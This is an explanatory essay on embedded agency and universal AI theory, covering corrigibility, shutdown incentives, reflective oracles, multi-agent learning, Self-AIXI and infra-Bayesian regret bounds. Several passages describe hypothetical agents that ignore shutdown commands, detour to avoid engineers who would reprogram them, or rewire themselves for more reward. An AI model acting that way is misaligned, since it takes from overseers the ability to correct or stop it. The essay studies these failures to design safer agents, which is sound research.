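In Carey's example, some robots have an error in the code that turns facts into values. A robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe action worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. This robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it treats an order to take the safe action as a mistake and takes the risky one whatever the human orders. In 5 percent of games, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the result is −50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average, and no game can yield more than 2, so the human's average result is negative whatever orders they give.

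A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey then considered several repairs:

- Engineers can hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys, for an average result of 0.9. But if there is a route on which the command doesn't work, a faulty robot takes it.
- They can pay the robot a large reward for shutting down. Then robots without the error shut down too, and nobody gets any work done.
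- They can pay exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on, an idea of the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, the robot accepts shutdown if the detour costs it a little and takes the detour if it gains a little, for instance because parts of the shutdown mechanism are useful elsewhere.

Another proposal has the robot obey every order for a trial period and then check how well its model predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check even though it uses a single label for two actions, one good and one bad. It sees the human order "the action" every time, gives its model a perfect score, and always performs the bad action after the trial. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

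*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes a debate about whether it is good or bad that a robot obeys commands only because it treats them as evidence of what people want. This is useful when a toddler presses the off switch, because the robot can ignore the command. But people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the robot, and it may then interpret the command using the same model that contains the mistake. Carey argues that full protection would require a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A robot that is part of its world faces this limit in any case. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it, and he thinks such a robot is feasible.

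Later work suggests that part of the problem is combining all of a machine's aims into one number. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes worlds in which an agent can be switched off and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or can rewire itself to receive more than twice the highest ordinary reward forever. Its main negative result is that no single reward function makes an agent meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in all such worlds. The paper instead proposes ranking separate rewards with safety first, so that the task reward only decides among options that safety allows. The machine still has to recognize which actions are shutdown and tampering, though, and Carey's robot with one label for two actions would get that wrong.

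### False assumptions that designers choose

False assumptions can also make a machine safer, as the agent that walks past its user shows. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, state the difference between an agent that takes changes to itself into account and one that ignores them. They make the agent's policy at each step a part of the world that events can alter. An agent that considers adopting policy π at time t can then calculate either of two expected utilities:

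$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{set } \pi_t = \pi] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{set } \pi_t = \pi_{t+1} = \dots = \pi]$$

The first includes whatever will later happen to the policy. The second relies on what Flint calls the fixed policy assumption.

Suppose the delivery robot has time for 20 deliveries and values each at 1. The direct route passes a workshop where engineers will turn the robot into a floor cleaner. A detour avoids the workshop but leaves time for only 18 deliveries. The direct route is worth 0 and the detour 18 by the first calculation, so the robot avoids the engineers. The direct route is worth 20 by the second, so the robot goes past the workshop and the engineers convert it.

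Some learning methods behave this way even though nobody intended it as a safety measure. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, scores each action as if the agent will act optimally from then on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that such an agent in effect ignores the possibility that someone will change its software.

Armstrong applied a similar idea to an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Suppose people ask an oracle for a company's share price next month and reward it for accuracy. If it predicts a collapse, it may cause a panic that proves it right, so it has a reason to choose predictions that fulfil themselves. In Armstrong's design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and only hidden answers earn a score. If this happens one time in a hundred, the oracle's expected reward is

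$$0.01 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{nobody reads the answer}] + 0.99 \times 0$$

The oracle's best answer is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it, so the oracle acts as if it has no readers, although it may know that it usually does. It can't properly answer questions about what will happen after people hear its answer. The design also fails if the oracle can influence which answers stay hidden.

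A reader of Bensinger's posts wondered whether dualism itself could serve as a safety measure, since a machine that can't conceive of modifying itself would be slow to improve itself and easier to switch off. If it tried to seize more computing power, it might overwrite its own hardware and destroy itself. Bensinger replied that such a machine would probably break before it became generally intelligent, while another team built a dangerous machine with a cruder method. The dualistic machine would also ignore any goal that people couldn't express as a pattern of sensory input.

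Yudkowsky replied that neither AIXI nor Solomonoff's method will work as a conceptual foundation, so replacing them is part of building a safe machine. He still considered Hutter's approach much closer to a clean design than improvised programs such as Eurisko, an early AI system that revised its own rules. He objected to relying on a theory with this gap, whether or not the gap is convenient.

AIXI's blind spot may also be an unreliable fuse. If Wyeth is right that AIXI could learn to protect itself after harmless surgery, the blind spot might disappear just when AIXI had become capable enough for people to need the fuse.

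The designers of the oracle and the floor cleaner put the false assumption in the rule for scoring options and left the model of the world alone. The robot can still predict that the engineers will reprogram it, and the oracle can predict that people will read its answer, but neither uses that prediction when choosing. A dualistic machine, by contrast, has no hypothesis about its own computation, and this can affect any prediction that involves its hardware. Designers who make an assumption deliberately can also work out in advance what the machine will do when it is false, as with the robot that rolls into the workshop. Nobody could do this for Carey's sign error, because nobody knew it was there.

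A false assumption still has drawbacks when designers choose it deliberately. The robot that ignores changes to itself won't avoid engineers who want to reprogram it, but it won't avoid a vandal who wants to do the same. It may also start things that are safe only if it finishes them. For example, it might set a vase down on the stairs, intending to come back for it, and then be reprogrammed to clean floors before it does.

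Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches to deference. A machine would learn what its user wants but plan as if nobody would change its method of learning, so it would have no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning went wrong and the user noticed in time, the user could replace it with a rule that follows the latest instructions.

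## Can an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself?

AIXI has no true hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are computer programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. Several of the failures described so far, including the anvil problem, stem from this gap. If an agent's hypothesis class included worlds with the agent in them, the guarantees that depend on realizability would apply to it. Researchers have tried to include such worlds by changing what the agent predicts and by enlarging the class of programs it considers.

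### Joint AIXI

The simplest change is to have AIXI predict its own actions. The original AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the observations and rewards that follow. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that uses Solomonoff's method to predict actions and observations together as a single sequence. To judge an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and predicts what is likely to come next. Other researchers had assumed that an agent like this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

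Wyeth and Hutter compare Joint AIXI with the original AIXI in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the world sends the same digit back. The original AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. If the copying world has a prior weight of w, AIXI assigns the correct observations a combined probability of at least w, however many there are. But for some sequences of actions, the combined probability Joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations falls toward zero, and it never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will be a copy.

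The difference arises because a joint hypothesis must also predict the actions, and an adversary can choose actions that no program generates. Then no hypothesis in the class fits the whole sequence, even though the rule for the observations is trivial.

Some of the programs in Solomonoff's method stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next digit add up to less than 1. It helps to normalize them, which means dividing each one by their total. Suppose joint AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to the copy and 0.001 to the other digit. Dividing by the total, 0.601, raises the probability of the copy to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this step, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic world in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions.

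The original version fails because it repeatedly assigns an appreciable probability to receiving no digit at all, which Martin and colleagues would interpret as a probability of death. Predicting the wrong digit can't be the cause, because the normalized version succeeds on the same series of actions.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave if someone could run it. An adversary chooses the bad series of actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a series. The bad series is uncomputable, but that doesn't rule out joint AIXI producing it, because joint AIXI's actions are uncomputable too. It is also unknown whether the normalized version learns worlds that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely.

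### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

The other approach is to give the programs in the hypothesis class more power, but a more powerful computer isn't enough. Suppose every agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program ever stops. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that an agent with this device can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict another agent that has the device, so the original problem recurs.

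Their reflective oracle avoids this because it also answers questions about programs that consult it. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and has the form "Does M return 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle O answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, according to this rule:

$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

Here M^O is the program M running with access to the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

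The random answers are necessary because of programs like L, which contains its own code. L queries the oracle about whether L returns 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer to this query would therefore always be wrong.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 0.5, then 1 − x is above 0.5, and the rule requires x to be 1. If x is above 0.5, the rule requires x to be 0. The only consistent value is x = 0.5. L then returns 1 exactly half the time, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

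It is harder to show that one oracle can answer every question consistently, since infinitely many programs can ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove it with a fixed-point argument. Imagine two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other lists the probability that each program returns 1. A procedure revises both tables:

- For each program, it looks at the first step. After an ordinary step, the program's probability is that of whatever remains to be run. If the step is a coin flip, the probability is the average over the two ways the program could continue. If the step is a question to the oracle, it is again an average, weighted by the oracle's probability of each answer.
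- For each question (M, p), it compares M's probability with p. If M's probability is higher, the oracle's probability of answering yes becomes 1. If it is lower, that becomes 0. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.

If this procedure can leave a pair of tables unchanged, that pair describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists.

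The program L illustrates the idea in one dimension, on a graph with the oracle's actual probability x on the horizontal axis and the probability that the rule requires on the vertical axis. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the actual and required probabilities are equal there. The graph is at 1 when x is below 0.5 and at 0 when x is above 0.5. At x = 0.5 the rule allows every value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line connects the two parts and crosses the diagonal. Without that line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

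### How two equals play matching pennies

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

The probability that E returns 1 is more than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is more than one half, and takes the answer as its action. It never runs its opponent's code, so two such agents don't get stuck simulating each other.

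In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Let action 1 be heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players, respectively, choose heads. For the first player, heads is worth q and tails 1 − q, so its program E returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − p and tails p, so its program returns 1 with probability 1 − p.

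The first player therefore chooses heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below it. The second chooses heads if p is below one half and tails if p is above it. If q were above one half, p would be 1, which would make q equal to 0. If q were below one half, p would be 0, which would make q equal to 1. So q must be one half. By the same reasoning, p must also be one half, so both players choose at random with equal odds.

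This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players reach it without being told to randomize, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Each player is another program in the other's world. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with a finite number of players and actions, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

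### Learning about other learners

The players in that example know each other's code. In the grain-of-truth problem, players have to learn how the others behave, so each player's hypotheses must include the others' strategies.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work. Suppose player 1's best strategy isn't in the class that player 2 considers. We can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's class. Adding that strategy changes player 1's best strategy, and so on. The class has to be large enough from the start to include the best strategies of agents that use the class.

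Leike and colleagues found such a class in 2016. It contains every world that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. They show that a Bayesian's weighted average over all these worlds is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can compute the best policy for any world in the class. Such a program can therefore compute what a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are this class would do, so the class also includes worlds that contain several of these agents.

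Wyeth and Hutter also improved on the earlier proof that a reflective oracle exists, which didn't show how to find one. Their procedure numbers all possible questions and builds a series of tables of answers. Each table covers one more question than the last, with twice the precision. The procedure checks each table by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Every answer converges to its correct value, although nobody can tell how close it is at any point. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has proved for the original AIXI. In this sense, an AIXI that can reason about its equals is easier to approximate than the original.

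Leike and colleagues inferred that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium, because the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved this in 1993 for players with a grain of truth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, had not fully stated or proved the convergence result. They prove it, show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesians, and extend the oracle to agents with more than two actions.

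The new proof constructs a single strategy, ζ (zeta), which represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy π in the class there is a constant c above zero such that, for any series of moves,

$$\zeta(\text{moves}) \ge c\,\pi(\text{moves})$$

This inequality is the same as the one that limits the total error of a Bayesian whose class contains the truth, except that c replaces the prior weight. If each player starts with ζ as its model of every opponent and plays the best reply, then with probability 1 the players eventually behave almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone.

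### Why earlier impossibility proofs don't apply

Game theorists had published several proofs that seemed to rule this out. One, by John Nachbar, lists four reasonable requirements that no class of strategies can meet at once. One requirement is that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that picks only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives a reasonable probability. Wyeth and colleagues' class doesn't meet this requirement. If all the programs are numbered, the class includes a strategy that, at step t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program t would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so at some step it picks an action that this strategy would never take.

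Another proof, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, uses matching pennies, where a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails look equally good. Tiny random changes to the payoffs reduce the probability of an exact tie to zero, so the players stop randomizing. They then either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to exploit an opponent.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class allows only payoffs that a program can compute, which excludes arbitrary random changes. The oracle also has some influence over the players' beliefs, because it determines what a program in the class counts as predicting when that program runs forever without an answer. This can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it is hard to see what would adjust the beliefs of two physical machines so precisely.

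### A true hypothesis doesn't guarantee good actions

The results for repeated games assume that the players know the rules. If the players have to learn the rules too, a Bayesian agent can act badly forever even when its hypothesis class contains the truth.

Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one. The first would win every round if it always played heads, and the second would win every round if it played the opposite of the first agent's pattern. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability to worlds in which departing from its current pattern leads to zero reward forever. Neither agent therefore tries anything else, so neither finds out that this is false. Although both have a grain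 of truth, they never reach an equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that tails is safe and profitable, it acts on that hypothesis about one time in ten. They prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing an almost best reply approaches 1. This holds for any computable game, even if the agents don't know at the start that other agents exist.

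The agents pay for this by taking risks. The proof uses a standard called asymptotic optimality, which requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(h) - V^{\pi}(h)\right] \to 0$$

where h is the history so far, V*(h) is the most reward that any policy could still expect after h, and V^π(h) is what the agent's own policy can expect. The comparison begins from wherever the agent has ended up. If a robot pulls a lever that destroys it, no policy can earn anything afterward, so both values are 0 and the robot meets the standard perfectly. Cautious Bayesians can get stuck in bad habits, and Thompson samplers can meet this standard by destroying themselves.

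An equilibrium may also be bad for everyone in it. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma needn't end up cooperating, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Self-AIXI

These agents can predict other agents, but they still plan as if they will always choose perfectly themselves. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced an agent without this assumption. Their Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict its actions from its record of past ones. At each step, it picks

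$$a_t \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where ξ is its model of the environment and ζ is its model of itself. The value V is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI searches through every possible plan, but Self-AIXI looks for the best next step and relies on self-prediction for the rest.

The delivery robot declined a faster processor because it assumed its future choices would be perfect even without it. A robot that predicted its own choices could see that the upgrade was worth its price, if its model of itself included the processor's effect.

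Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, so it eventually chooses as well as AIXI does, without AIXI's search. Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the proof. The proof assumes that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers contains its own policy, but gives no example of such a class, though reflective oracles provide one.

The proof also needs a condition on how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that any choice of classes meets this condition. To see why some such condition is necessary, suppose a robot can turn right for a sure reward of 6, or turn left and then choose between two doors, one with a reward of 10 and the other with none. If it reached the doors, it would choose the good one, but its model of itself gives that choice a probability of only 0.5. It therefore values the left turn at 5 and turns right. Because it never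 sees itself choose a door, it may never learn that it would have chosen the good one.

### Agents that learn about the world from their own choices

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, so it can't treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by using hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent. If a universe contains two similar agents, each one's actions are evidence about what the other will do.

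Suppose that a robot plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the other player. The robot gives a probability of 0.5 to a universe in which the other player is a copy that always makes the same choice. In the alternative, the other player is a stranger who cooperates half the time. Before it decides, the robot considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect in either universe. The expected rewards are

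$$\text{cooperate: } 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

so the robot cooperates. It would do so whenever the probability of a copy was above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's would always defect.

Philosophers call the robot's method evidential decision theory, because it picks the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so an agent following it defects even against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential method is the rational one for agents that are part of their world. They prove that a prior favoring simple universes always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent can be shorter than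 one for a universe with two unrelated agents, because it has to include the agent's code only once.

The same link between action and world can mislead an agent, as with the robot that would turn right mainly if its circuits were damaged. Suppose that it gives damage a probability of 0.001, and that it turns right half the time if damaged and once in 100,000 times if healthy. Given that it turns right, the probability of damage is

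$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.98$$

The robot therefore avoids turning right. The inference about the copy is useful because copies do make the same choice, but choosing to turn right doesn't damage any circuits. An agent that treats its choices as evidence needs a way to tell these cases apart, or enough experience of deliberate right turns to correct the estimate.

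Meulemans and colleagues prove that when several of these agents learn together and each has a grain of truth, they approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their beliefs about these relations are also true.

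The word "subjective" matters because a grain of truth ensures only that the agents learn to predict what actually happens. Two robots that always cooperate never see what would have happened if one had defected. Each may cooperate because it believes that the other would copy a defection, and this belief could be false without either finding out. Two robots that always defect could be stuck in the same way.

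To meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues design a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor. It can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, without needing a reflective oracle. They prove that it exists, but no computer could run it in full, because no program can learn to predict every computable universe.

### What these theories still leave outside the world

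The main objection to all this work is that its agents have unlimited computing power. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, but an agent with a reflective oracle is as powerful as the world it predicts. The argument that a robot's computer can't simulate its whole world doesn't apply to the oracle, because it answers each question in one step, however long the program in the question would take to run. This works only because the oracle, which does the hardest part of the agent's thinking, runs outside the world that contains the agent's choices.

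Realizability therefore returns, and the agent has a true hypothesis about itself, only if the laws of physics supply a reflective oracle, which ours may not. The hypothesis class includes every ordinary computable world, but no such world can contain the ideal agent, because the agent needs the oracle and Leike and colleagues show that no computer can reproduce one. A computable approximation of the agent could exist in an ordinary world, and the ideal agent's class would include that world. But the theorems describe the ideal agent and don't establish how well an approximation would do after a given amount of computing.

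Such an approximation could be very slow. For ten questions and a precision of about one part in a thousand, Leike and colleagues' search covers roughly 10^30 possible tables. It doesn't have to check them all, but there is no known point at which it can safely stop.

All the agents also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. With one reflective oracle both keep left, and with another both keep right. Robots that share an oracle can therefore coordinate the first time they meet, without signalling. If they have different oracles, each may be wrong about the other, and the problem of misspecification returns. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They think it more plausible for an agent predicting itself, and suggest more speculatively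 that it might suit members of a common culture.

These theories also take an agent's goals as given. In Fallenstein and colleagues' model, a table lists the utility of every outcome. Agents in the other theories receive their rewards along with their observations, as AIXI does. A robot with perfect knowledge of every other agent in the building could still put a brick on the pressure plate. The theories don't explain which physical events count as an action either. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has a program that gives the outcome of each action, the information that was missing in Soares's Heating Up game.

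Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have limited computing power. They study unlimited ones anyway because real machines are both limited and part of their world, which makes it difficult to tell which of these causes a particular problem. A theory without the limits can separate the two. They show that the presence of equally powerful agents doesn't by itself prevent an agent from having a true hypothesis about its world, so the remaining obstacle for a physical machine is its size.

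Orseau and Ring had gone much further in 2012. They first let the agent and its environment share the same memory, and then had the environment carry out all of the agent's computation. In the final version, the agent is just a group of bits in the world's memory, which the world can change like any others. Their definition of intelligence accounts for the limits on such an agent's time and memory, but the theory gives little guidance on how the agent should think. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

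An agent that regards its future self as an ordinary part of the world can also fail in new ways. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Fallenstein and Soares in which some simple agents of this kind put off an important task forever. Suppose a robot has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. It presses the button today unless it can prove that it will do so later. Because the robot trusts its future reasoning, it argues that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later still. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing today. The same argument works every day, so the robot never presses the button.

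## Can an agent act well when none of its hypotheses is true?

Reflective oracles give an agent a true hypothesis about its world, but no computer can reproduce them, so a physical machine has to rely on something weaker. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis be true while leaving out most of the world. Logical induction doesn't require a true hypothesis, only that nobody can get rich by betting against the agent.

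Infra-Bayesianism dates from 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa), argues that an agent can't hope to learn an environment more complex than itself, but that it can learn some of the environment's properties, such as "every other bit is a 0". Appel and Kosoy represent such a property by the set of all probability distributions that have it. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. For a single coin toss, one such set contains every distribution with a probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.45.

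The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of a set. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges a plan by the worst member. If f is a reward and Ψ is a set of distributions, the worst-case expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

An agent with several hypotheses h, each with a prior weight w_h, averages their worst cases. It chooses the policy

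$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_h w_h \min_{\mu \in h(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U]$$

where h(π) is the set of distributions that h allows if the agent follows π. If every set has one member, this is the ordinary rule for choosing.

### A game with bits

Suppose an agent receives an endless series of bits, two per round. Before each round it must predict either the odd-numbered bit or the even-numbered one. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1 for an even-numbered bit and 1.5 for an odd-numbered bit, and a wrong prediction earns nothing. The agent's only hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0.

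Predicting 0 for the even bit guarantees a reward of 1. For the odd bit, suppose the agent guesses 1 with probability g and the bit is 1 with probability q. The expected reward is

$$1.5\,[\,gq + (1-g)(1-q)\,]$$

The hypothesis allows any q from 0 to 1. If g is above one half, the worst case is q = 0, and if g is below one half, it is q = 1. The best choice of g is therefore 1/2, which guarantees 0.75. Predicting the even bit scores 1, so the agent does that instead. It has no model of the odd bits, which could come from a rival or from a process that no computer can reproduce.

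Even the 0.75 depends on the assumption that the source of the odd bits can't read the agent's guess before sending the bit. Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume this, because an embedded agent's random number generator is also part of the world. If the source can read the generator's output, the agent has no guaranteed accuracy on the odd bits.

A Bayesian who gave each odd bit a probability of one half would also predict the even bit. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP (2021), asked why an agent shouldn't just average over the set like this. Kosoy answered that any average makes definite predictions about the odd bits, so errors about odd bits can spoil what the agent learns about even ones. Suppose hypothesis A says that every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are random, while B says that each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and each odd bit is 1 with probability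 0.9. If in fact every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.54/0.5 = 1.08. After 200 rounds the odds have shifted by a factor of nearly five million. The Bayesian has seen 200 even bits, all 0, and is almost certain that the next one has a 40 percent chance of being 1. A hypothesis that makes no predictions about the odd bits can't be ruled out this way, because the odd bits don't count as evidence against it.

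### What a regret bound promises

The agent in this game had the right hypothesis from the start. An agent with many partial hypotheses has to learn which of them hold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure its success by regret. For a hypothesis M, let f^M(a) be the worst-case expected reward of action a. The regret over T rounds is

$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\left(T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[r_1 + \dots + r_T\right]\right)$$

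Here θ is an environment that satisfies M in every round but can otherwise react to anything the agent has done. The first term is what an agent that knew M could have guaranteed. The second is what the learner earns on average.

A regret bound limits this shortfall for every M in the hypothesis class. If the limit over T rounds is 10√T, the agent falls short by at most 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and by at most 0.01 per round over a million rounds. In the game with bits, an agent with such a bound eventually averages at least about 1 per round.

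Even if the odd bits happen to be all 1s, the bound for "every even bit is 0" doesn't guarantee 1.5 per round. But several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains "every odd bit is 1", low regret against that hypothesis means the agent's average approaches 1.5. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against its whole class will exploit a harmless environment to the extent that its hypotheses can describe the environment's regularities.

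The theory therefore weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the class must still contain a true hypothesis, though a partial one. If an even-numbered bit is occasionally 1 and no hypothesis allows for this, the guarantee no longer holds.

Learning theorists more often compare a learner with the best policy in some list, whatever the environment does. Kosoy and Pathak explain that this standard is hard for agents that act to meet, because regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, a factor of a million for a trillion policies. Appel and Kosoy mention a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. They avoid this result by comparing the learner only with what it could have guaranteed.

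These bounds, like the standard that Thompson samplers meet, don't protect an agent from fatal mistakes. A hypothesis must hold in every round, whatever the agent did before, and nobody can guarantee a destroyed robot any reward. In Appel and Kosoy's version for longer tasks, the world resets after each episode.

### How hard it is to learn partial hypotheses

Kosoy proved the first bound of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called "arms" by analogy with slot machines. Her bound grows with √T for a broad class of such problems, but she left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve it. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. They also proved √T bounds for tasks with several steps, improving on the earlier T^(2/3), but their algorithm isn't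 efficient either.

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle in reasonable time. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible, which starts out very small. The simpler version of the algorithm repeats three steps:

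1. Find the worst outcome in the region for each arm, and choose the arm for which this is best. If the region contains no outcome at all for some arm, choose that arm.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

A small region makes the worst cases look better than they are, so the learner tries arms that might be good. If the average falls inside the region, the arm has paid about as much as the learner expected, and little is lost. If it falls outside, the learner may have wasted n rounds. But each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so there are only about log n of them. Apart from logarithms, the total regret is

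$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives a regret on the order of 10,000. A better version stops playing an arm as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the region, which reduces the regret to about √T, or on the order of 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The learner may never identify the true hypothesis, because it learns nothing about outcomes that the environment could produce but never does. It doesn't need to.

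Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, which is an ordinary case. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis then probably couldn't find its best arm efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard. This is awkward for the theory, since an embedded agent needs partial hypotheses precisely because its computing power is limited.

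### The price of caution

The robot crossed the footbridge because ten thousand ordinary sensor readings had convinced it of a hypothesis that happened to predict the bridge was harmless. It would have stayed off if its class had also contained a partial hypothesis, one that predicted the same readings but made no prediction about bridges. The readings couldn't have favoured either hypothesis over the other, and the partial one allows for the bridge being fatal.

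The agent would also have stayed off a safe bridge. If none of its hypotheses covered carpets, it would refuse to cross a carpet too. To move at all, it needs hypotheses that guarantee something about floors. Its designers have to supply these hypotheses, which may be wrong.

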